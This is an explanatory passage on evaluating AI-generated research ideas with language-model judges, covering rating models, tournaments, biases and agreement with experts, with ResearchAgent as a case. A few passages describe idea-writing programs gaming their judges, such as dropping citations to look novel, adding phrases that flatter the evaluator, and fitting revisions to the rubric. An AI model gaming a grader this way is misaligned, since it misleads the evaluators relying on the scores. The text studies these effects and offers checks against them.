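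Thirty comparisons are too few to reliably order the top two ideas in the example. The detector idea leads by 77 points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 110 points behind to 260 points ahead. More calls to the same judge would narrow the interval but would not remove the judge's biases.

Studies usually estimate such intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the observed results and recalculating the scores each time. Ma and colleagues did this for their head-to-head scores, drawing whole topics to keep all the verdicts on a topic together. Two verdicts on the same pair, shown in opposite orders, are related, so treating them as separate evidence would make the intervals too narrow.

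The Bradley–Terry model fits the results of Ma and colleagues fairly well. On novelty, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts gave InsightAgents a rating of 1,414 and AI Scientist-v2 a rating of 1,021. That gap implies that InsightAgents should win 91% of the time, and it scored 89%. But ratings from different studies cannot be compared, because each study's average rating is arbitrary and the opponents differ. ResearchAgent has an overall rating of 839 in Ideation Arena, where it ran on GPT-4o and human experts voted, and an average of 888 from GPT-5.6 Sol in the study by Ma and colleagues, but the higher number is not evidence that ResearchAgent has improved.

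### Ranking many ideas with a Swiss tournament

Comparing every pair becomes expensive when a program has written hundreds of ideas. Si and colleagues' program generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, and about 5% remained after they removed near-duplicates. Comparing every pair among the roughly 200 remaining ideas would take 19,900 comparisons.

A Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, turned the choices into a ranking. In each round, the judge compares every idea with another that has a similar number of points, and the winner gets one point. No idea is eliminated. After five rounds, each idea has between 0 and 5 points, and ranking 200 ideas has taken only 500 comparisons. Later rounds separate the ideas the judge prefers, because those ideas are now compared with each other.

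To choose the judge, Si and colleagues took papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and converted them into proposals. They paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked each model which had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. They then ran the tournament on 1,200 submissions with Claude as judge. After one round, the average human review score of the ten top-ranked papers was 0.56 points higher than that of the ten lowest-ranked. The gap was 1.73 points after five rounds and 1.30 after six.

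The researchers chose five rounds because that number gave the widest gap, so the reported gap is probably somewhat inflated. Five rounds also leave many papers tied. If every comparison has a winner and opponents always have equal points, about one paper in 32 wins all five rounds, or about 37 of the 1,200. Points alone therefore can't determine which of them make the top ten.

A good idea can easily drop out of the top group by bad luck. If a judge picks the better idea 71.4% of the time, the best idea has only a 19% chance of winning all five rounds. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 61.1%, the chance is 9%. These figures are rough, since a judge should do better on pairs where one idea is clearly better, but they show why a Swiss tournament is safer for producing a shortlist than for naming a winner. When one of the researchers reranked the program's ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 ideas chosen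 matched the automatic ranking's choices.

### Circular preferences

Win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths rank ideas from worst to best, but a judge's preferences may not fit any single ranking. For example, a judge can prefer the rewording idea to the detector idea, the detector idea to the lookup idea, and the lookup idea to the rewording idea. Researchers call such preferences non-transitive.

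Xu and colleagues measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle when it compares replies to chatbot instructions. They took three chatbots at a time and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each pair of replies in both orders. Its preferences formed a circle on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the rate was 21–23% in every case, near the 25% that tossing a coin for each verdict would produce.

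Position bias explains some of these circles, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced them when all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the ideas in each pair were swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different standards to different pairs. Each choice can then be defensible even though the three together give no ranking. For example, the judge might choose the rewording idea over the detector idea because it is easier to try, the detector idea over the lookup idea because it is more original, and the lookup idea over the rewording idea because it would catch more errors.

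If this explanation is right, judging one criterion at a time should produce fewer circles. A small test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) suggests that it does. Llama 3 70B's preferences were circular in 7.6% of cases when it judged overall quality and in 6.0% when it judged only how well a reply followed instructions. Changes to the prompt have helped less. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a checklist, circles became slightly less common. Having it reason step by step reduced position bias but made circles more common.

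Circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be less of a problem for ranking programs than *ELSPR* (2025) suggests. *ELSPR*, which proposes a method for removing them from training data, says they severely undermine the reliability of preference results. But Xu and colleagues found no circles among 20 chatbots once they had averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. A laboratory ranking individual ideas has no such average, so if its top three form a circle, the comparisons don't show which is best.

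Ratings from the Bradley–Terry model don't show circles of this kind. If idea A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by seven wins to three, then every idea has ten wins in 20 comparisons, and the model gives them equal strength. It then predicts an even split for every pair, although the judge had a clear preference in each one. Publishing the head-to-head results alongside the ratings lets readers see these circles.

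Small inconsistencies also make it less reliable to rank chatbots by their win rate against one fixed baseline, which is a common shortcut. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 chatbots 20 times, using each in turn as the baseline. On average, only 61% of chatbots held the same position in any two of these rankings. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model slightly raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

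### Choosing between comparisons and grades

Researchers often justify pairwise judging with evidence that it matches human opinion better than scoring does, and Ma and colleagues cite Liusie and colleagues for this. In that study, small openly available models judged texts such as news summaries, either by grading each one from 1 to 10 or by comparing them in pairs. On the summaries, the grades correlated with human ratings at about 0.20 at most. For most models with at least 3 billion parameters, the correlation rose to between 0.30 and 0.50 when they compared summaries instead.

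This is good evidence only about small models, since the largest in the study had 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT's grades for the same summaries reached 0.38 to 0.45, and Liusie and colleagues concluded that grading probably works only in larger models. The comparisons also used more model answers. Each summary was compared with 15 others in both orders, for 30 comparisons in total, while the basic grade came from a single answer at a temperature of 1. Probability-weighted grades narrowed the difference, though comparisons still did better in most cases. A 2026 judge such as GPT-5.6 Sol is so much stronger that the result is little help in choosing a format for it.

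Si and colleagues offer evidence closer to research ideas. They found that models predicted conference scores and decisions poorly but could often pick the accepted paper from a pair. However, badly calibrated scores may still put the papers in the right order, so a fair test would have used the scores to choose between the same pairs. In the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's expected grades did well on a test of that kind with chat replies, so a strong judge can rank texts well by scoring each one separately.

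The main evidence against pairwise comparison comes from Tripathi and colleagues. They took pairs of MT-Bench replies, noted which one the judges preferred, and had a model rewrite the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten reply in 35% of cases. When the same judges graded each reply separately, the order of the grades reversed in only 9%.

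Some of the 35% may be ordinary instability on close pairs. The 9% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that gave everything the same grade would never reverse an order. But a second experiment suggests that the graders were not simply insensitive. It used replies to requests with formatting rules that software could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. When the researchers made the rule-breaking reply more assertive, the reply that followed the rules still got the higher grade under separate grading. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse reply broke only one or two of the three rules.

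The judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias, so the 35% is not an estimate of GPT-4's error rate. Software also cannot check whether a research idea is novel, and separate grades may be less dependable for novelty than they were for formatting.

In the same study, judges rarely declared a tie when directly comparing two replies that both followed all the formatting rules, although the prompt offered that option. They did so in only 2–7% of cases, whereas separate grades for such replies were equal in 85–93%.

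Forcing a choice can enlarge a small bias because each verdict records which idea won but not by how much. Suppose two programs write equally good ideas, but one writes more confidently, which adds 0.1 to the judge's impression on a five-point scale. Suppose also that the difference between its impressions of two ideas varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the judge graded the ideas separately, they would usually all get a 4, and even the expected grades would differ by only 0.1. In direct comparisons, the more confident program would win 69% of the time, a lead of about 140 Elo points. A reader who saw only the Elo ratings would think its ideas were much better.

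The same arithmetic applies to a real difference in quality of 0.1, so comparisons can separate programs whose grades are tied. Comparisons are most useful when the ideas share a format and style, because little except quality can then affect the choice. If a program leads clearly in comparisons but its expected grades are almost the same as the other program's, someone should read a sample of the pairs to see what is influencing the judge's choices.

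Pairwise comparisons are useful for finding out which of two programs writes better ideas, or whether removing a component makes the ideas worse. They can't show whether any of the ideas is worth six months of work, because one idea will rank first even if all 200 are poor. A five-point score can show that, but only if someone has checked that experts would accept the ideas GPT-4 scores as a 4.

Comparisons can also include a minimum standard. The human experts in Ideation Arena could choose a winner, a tie or "Both Bad". Chen and colleagues tried counting each "Both Bad" as a loss for both ideas against an imaginary acceptable idea. This hardly changed the ranking, since even the six lowest-ranked systems received that answer in only 4.5% of their comparisons on average. A laboratory could do something similar with a model judge by adding a few real proposals that its experts consider just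 good enough and seeing which ideas rank above them.

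## Length, authorship and presentation: biases that affect both formats

A judge that favors long proposals, or proposals from its own model family, will still favor them when the order of the two ideas is swapped. It will also give them higher scores when it grades them one at a time.

These biases can easily affect judgments of research ideas, because language models write fluent, tidy and detailed proposals whether or not the idea is good, and a judge that cannot run the experiment has little besides the text to assess. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for 12 biases and found larger effects on everyday requests than on factual questions. They suggest that the everyday answers were closer in quality, so a bias could more easily change the verdict. Competing research ideas are often close in quality too.

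Detail can improve a proposal as well as lengthen it. The rewording proposal is better if it explains how to decide that two replies disagree, because nobody could run the experiment without that step. Adding three sentences on why society needs truthful chatbots would make the proposal longer without improving it.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in two cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21. A repeated list is easy to spot, though, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites two other studies in which GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality.

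Ye and colleagues lengthened one answer in a pair without improving it. GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in 91.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 97.7%. When the researchers repeated the comparison unchanged, the figures were 99.0% and 99.8%, so the padding changed about 7.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and 2% of GPT-4o's.

For newer judges, the evidence conflicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The score in this test is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Five models appeared in both studies:

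| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Since the judges are the same, the disagreement must come from the tests. A correlation over ordinary answers doesn't separate padding from completeness, and their effects can cancel out if a judge rewards one and penalises the other. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one rubric and one measure of length. The padding test is more relevant to grading research ideas, although a model wrote all the padding and people may pad their answers differently.

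Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even those that preferred padded answers could detect missing content.

Ma and colleagues told their judges to ignore length when comparing research proposals. The longer proposal won between 18.1% and 46.5% of the decided comparisons, depending on the judge, the criterion and the setting. This is good evidence that those judges did not strongly prefer longer proposals. They could still have a weak preference for length, because the programs that wrote the longer proposals may have produced worse ideas.

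Anyone can run the same pair of tests on 30 or so of their own ideas, making one copy of each that restates the motivation at greater length and another that leaves out steps of the method. A good judge should pick the padded copy no more often than the original, and should nearly always pick the original over the cut copy. For five-point scoring, the average grades of the originals and copies can be compared instead. The tests are worth running even on a judge that agrees well with people overall, since *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges differed in their preferences, including on length, in ways that overall accuracy can hide.

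### Citations, tone and formatting

To test for deference to authority, Ye and colleagues added an invented citation to one of two answers. GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in 84.6% of cases with the citation and 85.6% when nothing had changed, so the citation had almost no measurable effect. GPT-4o kept its verdict in 78.7% of cases with the citation and 92.5% without it, a difference of about 14 points.

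Tone had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or fearful, GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in 65.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 69.9%, compared with at least 99% for each when the judgment was repeated without changes. The judges generally marked emotional answers down. Research proposals are more often confident than fearful, and judges preferred the assertive rewrites that Tripathi and colleagues tested in direct comparisons.

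Later models still show these effects. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) put misleading cues into the prompts of several judges, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on factual questions was only 50.5% when the cue appealed to authority. No judge was at least 91% accurate under every kind of cue.

A citation can also count against a research idea. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge took a citation as a sign that the idea was unoriginal, so a program could raise its novelty grades by not citing the closest earlier work. Letting the judge look up papers did not remove the problem.

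Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale as the padding test, four of the judges preferred markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o preferred it by only 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, so they did not share this strong preference. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrote research ideas in different styles and found that style also influenced judges.

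Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-judge Robust?*, found that adding a short phrase unrelated to the content could raise a judge's grade. Single grading was more vulnerable than comparison. Tripathi and colleagues found the reverse for assertive wording, so neither format is safer against every kind of text. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a program that keeps whichever version of an idea scores highest may settle on such phrases by trial and error. A simple check is to delete any sentence that praises the proposal or addresses the evaluator, then see whether the grade falls.

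Other cues need to be tested the same way, one at a time. The researcher makes one copy of an idea with an irrelevant citation, another with firmer wording and a third with added headings. The researcher also has the model judge the unaltered idea twice, to see how often its verdict changes when the idea does not, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo in the test of fake citations.

### Rewriting ideas to a common template

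Removing most differences in presentation before judging is simpler than testing each cue separately, which takes time. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) converted ideas from four sources into a title, a motivation of 259–330 words and a method of 449–866 words. The researchers also deleted notes in which their own program flagged unresolved design choices, because no other source had such notes and a judge might have given the program's ideas lower scores for disclosing them.

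The rewriting must not make the idea better or worse. ResearchStudio-Idea required equations in every method, and a model that adds them to a vague proposal does some of the author's work. Cutting text can make an idea worse by removing a step it needs to work. Someone should check a sample of the rewritten proposals against the originals for both problems.

Judging the ideas before and after the rewriting gives an estimate of how much presentation mattered. In this invented example, program A writes long proposals with headings and lists, and program B writes short ones in plain prose. A judge compares their ideas on 400 topics and always picks a winner.

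| Version the judge sees | Wins for program A | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposals | 280 | 70% |
| Common template and length, with every step of the method and experiment | 256 | 64% |
| Common template and length, with only the central idea | 232 | 58% |

Program A started 20 points above an even split. Removing the differences in presentation cut six points, bringing it to 64%, and removing the detailed steps cut another six, bringing it to 58%. The remaining eight points reflect the idea itself. Whether the detail should count depends on who will use the ideas. The 64% is more relevant to a laboratory that wants plans it can run next week, and the 58% to one that wants starting points for its own researchers to develop.

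The six-point drops could be partly noise, which can be checked by counting the verdicts that changed in each direction. Suppose that after the first rewriting, 42 verdicts moved from A to B and 18 moved from B to A. The net change is 24 verdicts, or six points, with a 95% margin of error of just under four points. With only 100 topics and the same proportions, the margin would be about seven and a half points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

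The same test works for five-point scoring, using the difference between the programs' average grades instead of the win rate. If that difference hardly changes after a faithful rewriting, presentation probably did not cause it.

### Self-preference

A shared template removes most visible differences in format, but a judge may still favour text from its own model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote summaries, then compared their own with those written by other models and by people, with each pair shown in both orders. The models also graded single summaries from 1 to 5, and each score was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave them. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries in both formats.

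GPT-4 could tell which of two summaries it had written 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own. They call this initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. When they swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as its own on one of the two sets of articles, but showed no clear change on the other.

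The study had no independent measure of quality, so GPT-4's summaries may have been better. Zheng and colleagues also could not tell whether GPT-4 preferred its own answers because they were its own. It gave them a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but it favoured some other models too.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the summary test with a control. They took pairs in which GPT-5 had rated GPT-4's summary as the worse one. GPT-4 gave its own summary a 49% chance of being better on one set of articles and 47% on the other. When the researchers replaced that summary with an equally inferior one by another model, GPT-4 put its chance of being better 18 points higher on the first set and 23 points higher on the second. GPT-4 was therefore bad at spotting the worse summary, but it was not favouring its own.

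The samples were small (59 and 104 summaries), and the result depends on GPT-5's ratings. Across all their experiments, however, Roytburg and colleagues found that the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Much of it remained in some larger models. For example, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions the judge itself had answered incorrectly, and on those questions it was greater in more capable models. This is a concern for research ideas because a model that wrongly predicts that the rewording method will catch most errors is likely both to propose the method and to approve it.

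A judge can also favour answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so measuring how much more each judge supported its own family than the others made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look unbiased. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four families showed such a gap, with an average of 6.7 percentage points.

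Other evidence is less uniform. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own family, but found no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern among its frontier judges. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found that the bias varied by judge on research proposals. For an untested judge, an effect of a few percentage points seems a reasonable guess. A bias of that size would not matter when one program wins 80% of comparisons, but it could decide the result when one wins 52%.

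The method of Awuni and colleagues is easy to copy. Suppose a GPT judge gives a GPT-based program a 60% win rate against a Claude-based one, and a Claude judge gives it 52%. The ideas are the same, so the eight-point gap comes from the judges, but it doesn't show which judge is biased or whether both are. A judge from a third model family can help determine that. If all three put the same program ahead, self-preference is unlikely to explain the lead.

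### When the writer and the judge share a rubric

In ResearchAgent, GPT-4 wrote, reviewed and judged the ideas, and the revisions followed the same criteria as the final grading. Using the same criteria for both would be a problem even if GPT-4 treated all authors alike.

Suppose the rewording idea gets a 3 for significance, and the reviewing program's feedback is that the proposal does not explain its wider importance. The writing program adds a paragraph about medical and legal chatbots. The grade rises to 4 because the judge's rubric mentions wider importance, but the method and the 1,000 trivia questions have not changed. Feedback can also improve the idea itself, for instance if it leads to a comparison with the chatbot's own stated confidence. Nobody could tell from the grades alone whether a revision had improved the idea or only its presentation.

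Panickssery and colleagues suggest that when the same model writes and grades, the writer may learn to satisfy a misreading of the criteria that both share. Further feedback from that judge would not correct the misreading.

Baek and colleagues compared ResearchAgent with two earlier programs, SciMON and one built by Yang and colleagues. ResearchAgent's ideas scored 4.81 for significance, against 4.15 for SciMON's and 4.11 for the other program's, and the researchers credit part of its lead to the rounds of review and revision. The comparison probably favoured ResearchAgent, because the earlier programs were not designed around the scoring rubric. However, ResearchAgent led SciMON by only 0.07 on both clarity and feasibility, so revision did not simply inflate every score. It may be easier to make a proposal sound significant than to make it sound feasible.

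One way to check is to grade the first and last drafts on a new criterion that the writing and reviewing programs never saw. For the rewording idea, this might be whether the experiment would give a clear answer if the method failed. If the average grade rises by 0.6 on the original criteria but only 0.1 on the new one, most of the rise probably comes from fitting the rubric. A rise of 0.6 on both would be encouraging but not conclusive, because more polished writing can raise every grade through the halo effect. Experts who compare the two drafts without knowing which came first provide better evidence.

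Evaluators should not tell a model judge which draft came first. When Ye and colleagues showed judges the revision history along with a revised answer, GPT-4 Turbo's average grade rose from 8.31 to 8.45 and GPT-4o's fell from 7.44 to 7.20. These shifts are small, but hiding the history takes no extra effort.

### Judges from other families, and panels

A judge from a different model family than the writer cannot favour its own text and is less likely to share the writer's misreading of a rubric, but it may still have the other biases. In Soumik's formatting test, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown, so a panel of the three would usually have chosen it too.

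Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors:

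effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel's nine votes equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

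Panels are more useful than this suggests, because Kohli needed the human answers to find out which judge was best. Someone without expert grades has to pick blindly, and using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst judge alone. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge.

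The same study found that errors correlated at 0.53 between judges of the same family and at 0.34 between judges of different families. By the formula, three judges from one family count as about 1.5 votes, and three from different families as about 1.8. At a correlation of 0.34, no number of judges would count as more than about 2.9 votes. Adding a second or third family is therefore worthwhile, but adding more prompts for the same model achieves little.

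Having a second model check a judge's verdicts has the same limit. In *Chain-of-Models*, a checker from the judge's own model family corrected only a fraction of the errors caused by misleading cues, and which checker from another family worked best depended on the kind of cue.

The choice of panel members also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when the panel had a different mix of model families instead of a balance of all four. A study that uses a panel should therefore publish each judge's verdicts as well as the majority's. Readers should also be careful with unanimous verdicts. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about once in 10,000 cases.

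## Measuring agreement with experts, and what the ResearchAgent figures show

Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so studies usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of researchers in the field. They tend to report the result as a single number, such as 0.64 or 70%, which depends on the statistic used, the ideas chosen for the test and the experts who took part.

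### The statistics

For five-point grades, the usual choice is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two judges order the same ideas. In this invented example, an expert and a model judge have each ranked five ideas:

| Idea | Expert's rank | Judge's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rewording | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth idea | 4 | 5 | 1 |
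| Fifth idea | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, uses the sum of the squared differences. For n ideas without ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here that gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and exactly opposite orders give −1. Pearson's correlation uses the grades instead of the ranks.

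Neither correlation reflects how harsh a judge is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also met the paper's standard for human-level agreement on Cohen's kappa, which is based on how often labels match.

For choices between two ideas, the simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. But two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

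kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge picks the first idea half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. When judges strongly favour one verdict, 70% agreement can be no better than chance. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people who marked GPT-5's answers to mathematics questions agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.00. This could happen if one marker accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven, because chance agreement would then also be 70%.

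Ties also complicate the measurement of agreement. When Ma and colleagues had people compare research proposals, two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human verdict on about 64% of comparisons and picked the opposite winner on 10%. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it on about 65% and picked the opposite winner on 7%. A study should report both the rate of identical verdicts and the rate of opposite winners, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never pick the opposite winner.

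Si and colleagues used a coarser measure, accuracy on the top and bottom quarters of a ranking. Suppose experts have graded 40 ideas. The test uses the ten with the highest average grades and the ten with the lowest. A judge grades all the ideas, and any grade above the judge's median counts as a prediction that the idea is in the top group. If 14 of the 20 predictions are right, the accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

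This measure works even when each expert has read different ideas. To see how well people do on it, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. One half determined the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and the other half was tested against them. The reviewers' accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024. Experts who read only a proposal were therefore not much better than chance at identifying the ideas their colleagues considered best and worst.

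### The ResearchAgent test

Baek and colleagues started from 300 core papers, each with more than 20 citations. They used only papers that appeared after 1 May 2023 because GPT-4's training data reportedly ended that April. Computer science, medicine and engineering were the most common fields.

The study compared three versions of ResearchAgent. The simplest read only the core paper. The second also read related papers, and the full version added entities, which are concepts such as CRISPR that tend to appear alongside the paper's topics in other papers. GPT-4 graded problems, methods and experiments on five criteria each. The criteria for methods were clarity, innovativeness, rigour, validity and generalisability. In a separate test, GPT-4 chose between ideas from two versions.

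Ten researchers from the United States and South Korea, working in computer science, medicine or biology, did the same two tasks. Each had published at least three papers and judged only ideas that ResearchAgent had based on their own papers. This design is sensible because a paper's author should know which next steps would be new or feasible. Baek and colleagues had also tried judges from outside the field and found that this worked less well.

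The experts received six pages of instructions and could search the web. An expert typically judged nine complete ideas in an hour. Each idea had three parts, and each part was graded on five criteria, so the expert gave 135 grades in that hour, or about one every 27 seconds, including reading time.

Because of the cost, the experts fully judged only 150 ideas, in three rounds. Two people judged 20% of the ideas, which would be 30 of the 150. Baek and colleagues do not say who the second person was. It matters because two authors of the same paper were probably seldom among the ten recruits, so the second judge may have known the paper less well. The agreement figures were:

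| Who is compared | Format and statistic | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Scoring (Spearman) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Human and GPT-4 | Scoring (Spearman) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Two humans | Pairwise (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Human and GPT-4 | Pairwise (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Baek and colleagues describe the agreement between humans and GPT-4 as high and conclude that model-based evaluation is "a reasonable proxy" for judging research ideas.

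### Whether GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy

The scoring results support this conclusion only modestly. On every part of the idea, GPT-4's correlation with an expert was 0.18 or 0.19 lower than a second person's. The pairwise comparisons support it better, because there GPT-4 agreed with the experts at least as much as a second person did.

A correlation and a kappa are on different scales, so the higher figure for comparisons (0.71, against 0.64 for grades) does not show that GPT-4 compares ideas better than it grades them. In the example of five ideas, the expert and the judge put eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order. This 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.6 if each picks the first idea in a pair half the time, but the rank correlation between the same two lists is 0.8.

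The same rankings tend to produce a lower kappa than correlation, so GPT-4's higher kappas may mean that it did better at comparisons. The pairs may also have been easier to judge than the full set of graded ideas. A fair test would turn everyone's grades into choices on the same pairs and compute a kappa for both formats.

The sample was also small, at 30 ideas. The correlation of 0.67 between humans on experiments therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.83, which includes GPT-4's 0.49. The five grades on each part add some information, but much less than five times as many ideas would. If the kappas between humans come from about 30 pairs, each has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so GPT-4's lead of 0.09 on problems could easily be due to chance.

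Formal tests exist for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) requires the same people to annotate every item, which is hard to arrange when each expert judges only ideas based on their own papers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human grades for each item, replaces one with the model's grade, and checks whether the mixed grades agree with each other about as well as the all-human grades do. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the items. About 100 items are often enough, which is more than three times the number of ideas that two people judged for ResearchAgent.

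GPT-4 also wrote all the ideas in this test. A uniform bias toward its own writing would raise every score slightly, which would not change a correlation. But the agreement figures cover only GPT-4's ideas, which had already been revised to meet the grading criteria, so they are not evidence of how well it would grade proposals by people or other models.

A mixture of strong and weak programs can also raise agreement. Suppose two versions of a program write three ideas each. An expert ranks the better version's ideas 1, 2 and 3 and the other version's 4, 5 and 6. A judge ranks the same ideas 3, 2, 1 and 6, 5, 4. The judge reverses the expert's order within each version, yet its rank correlation with the expert is 0.54.

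Some of GPT-4's 0.64 may have arisen this way, because the experts and GPT-4 both preferred the full version of ResearchAgent to the simpler ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 texts written by 25 language models. The correlations for single texts ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and were substantially higher when ratings were averaged for each model. *EuroExec* (2026) found that a judge's ratings correlated better with people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other, and attributes this to the judge exaggerating the gap between the best and worst models.

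This is not a problem when the aim is to find out which program is better. The ResearchAgent study is fair evidence that GPT-4 could identify which version experts would prefer. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could pick the best ideas from a single version. A laboratory that wants to do that should calculate the correlation separately within each program.

The figures also depend on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The correlations were 0.43–0.61 with three experts and only 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, so they were not answering at random, but the experts predicted it no better than the judge did. Likewise, an agreement figure from researchers who judged extensions of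 their own papers may not apply to other reviewers.

### What a third expert would score

Most ideas in the ResearchAgent study had one human judge, so agreement between two people is roughly the right standard for GPT-4. Other studies compare the model judge's scores with the average of several experts' scores, but still use the correlation between two individual experts as the human standard. This favours the model judge because an average is easier to predict than one person's scores, since individual errors partly cancel.

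In *IdeaScientist*, two experts graded 50 proposals from nine systems, and their grades correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51–0.59 with the experts' average, and the researchers called model judges "a reasonable proxy for expert assessment". A fairer benchmark than 0.56 is how well a third, equally good expert's grades would correlate with that average.

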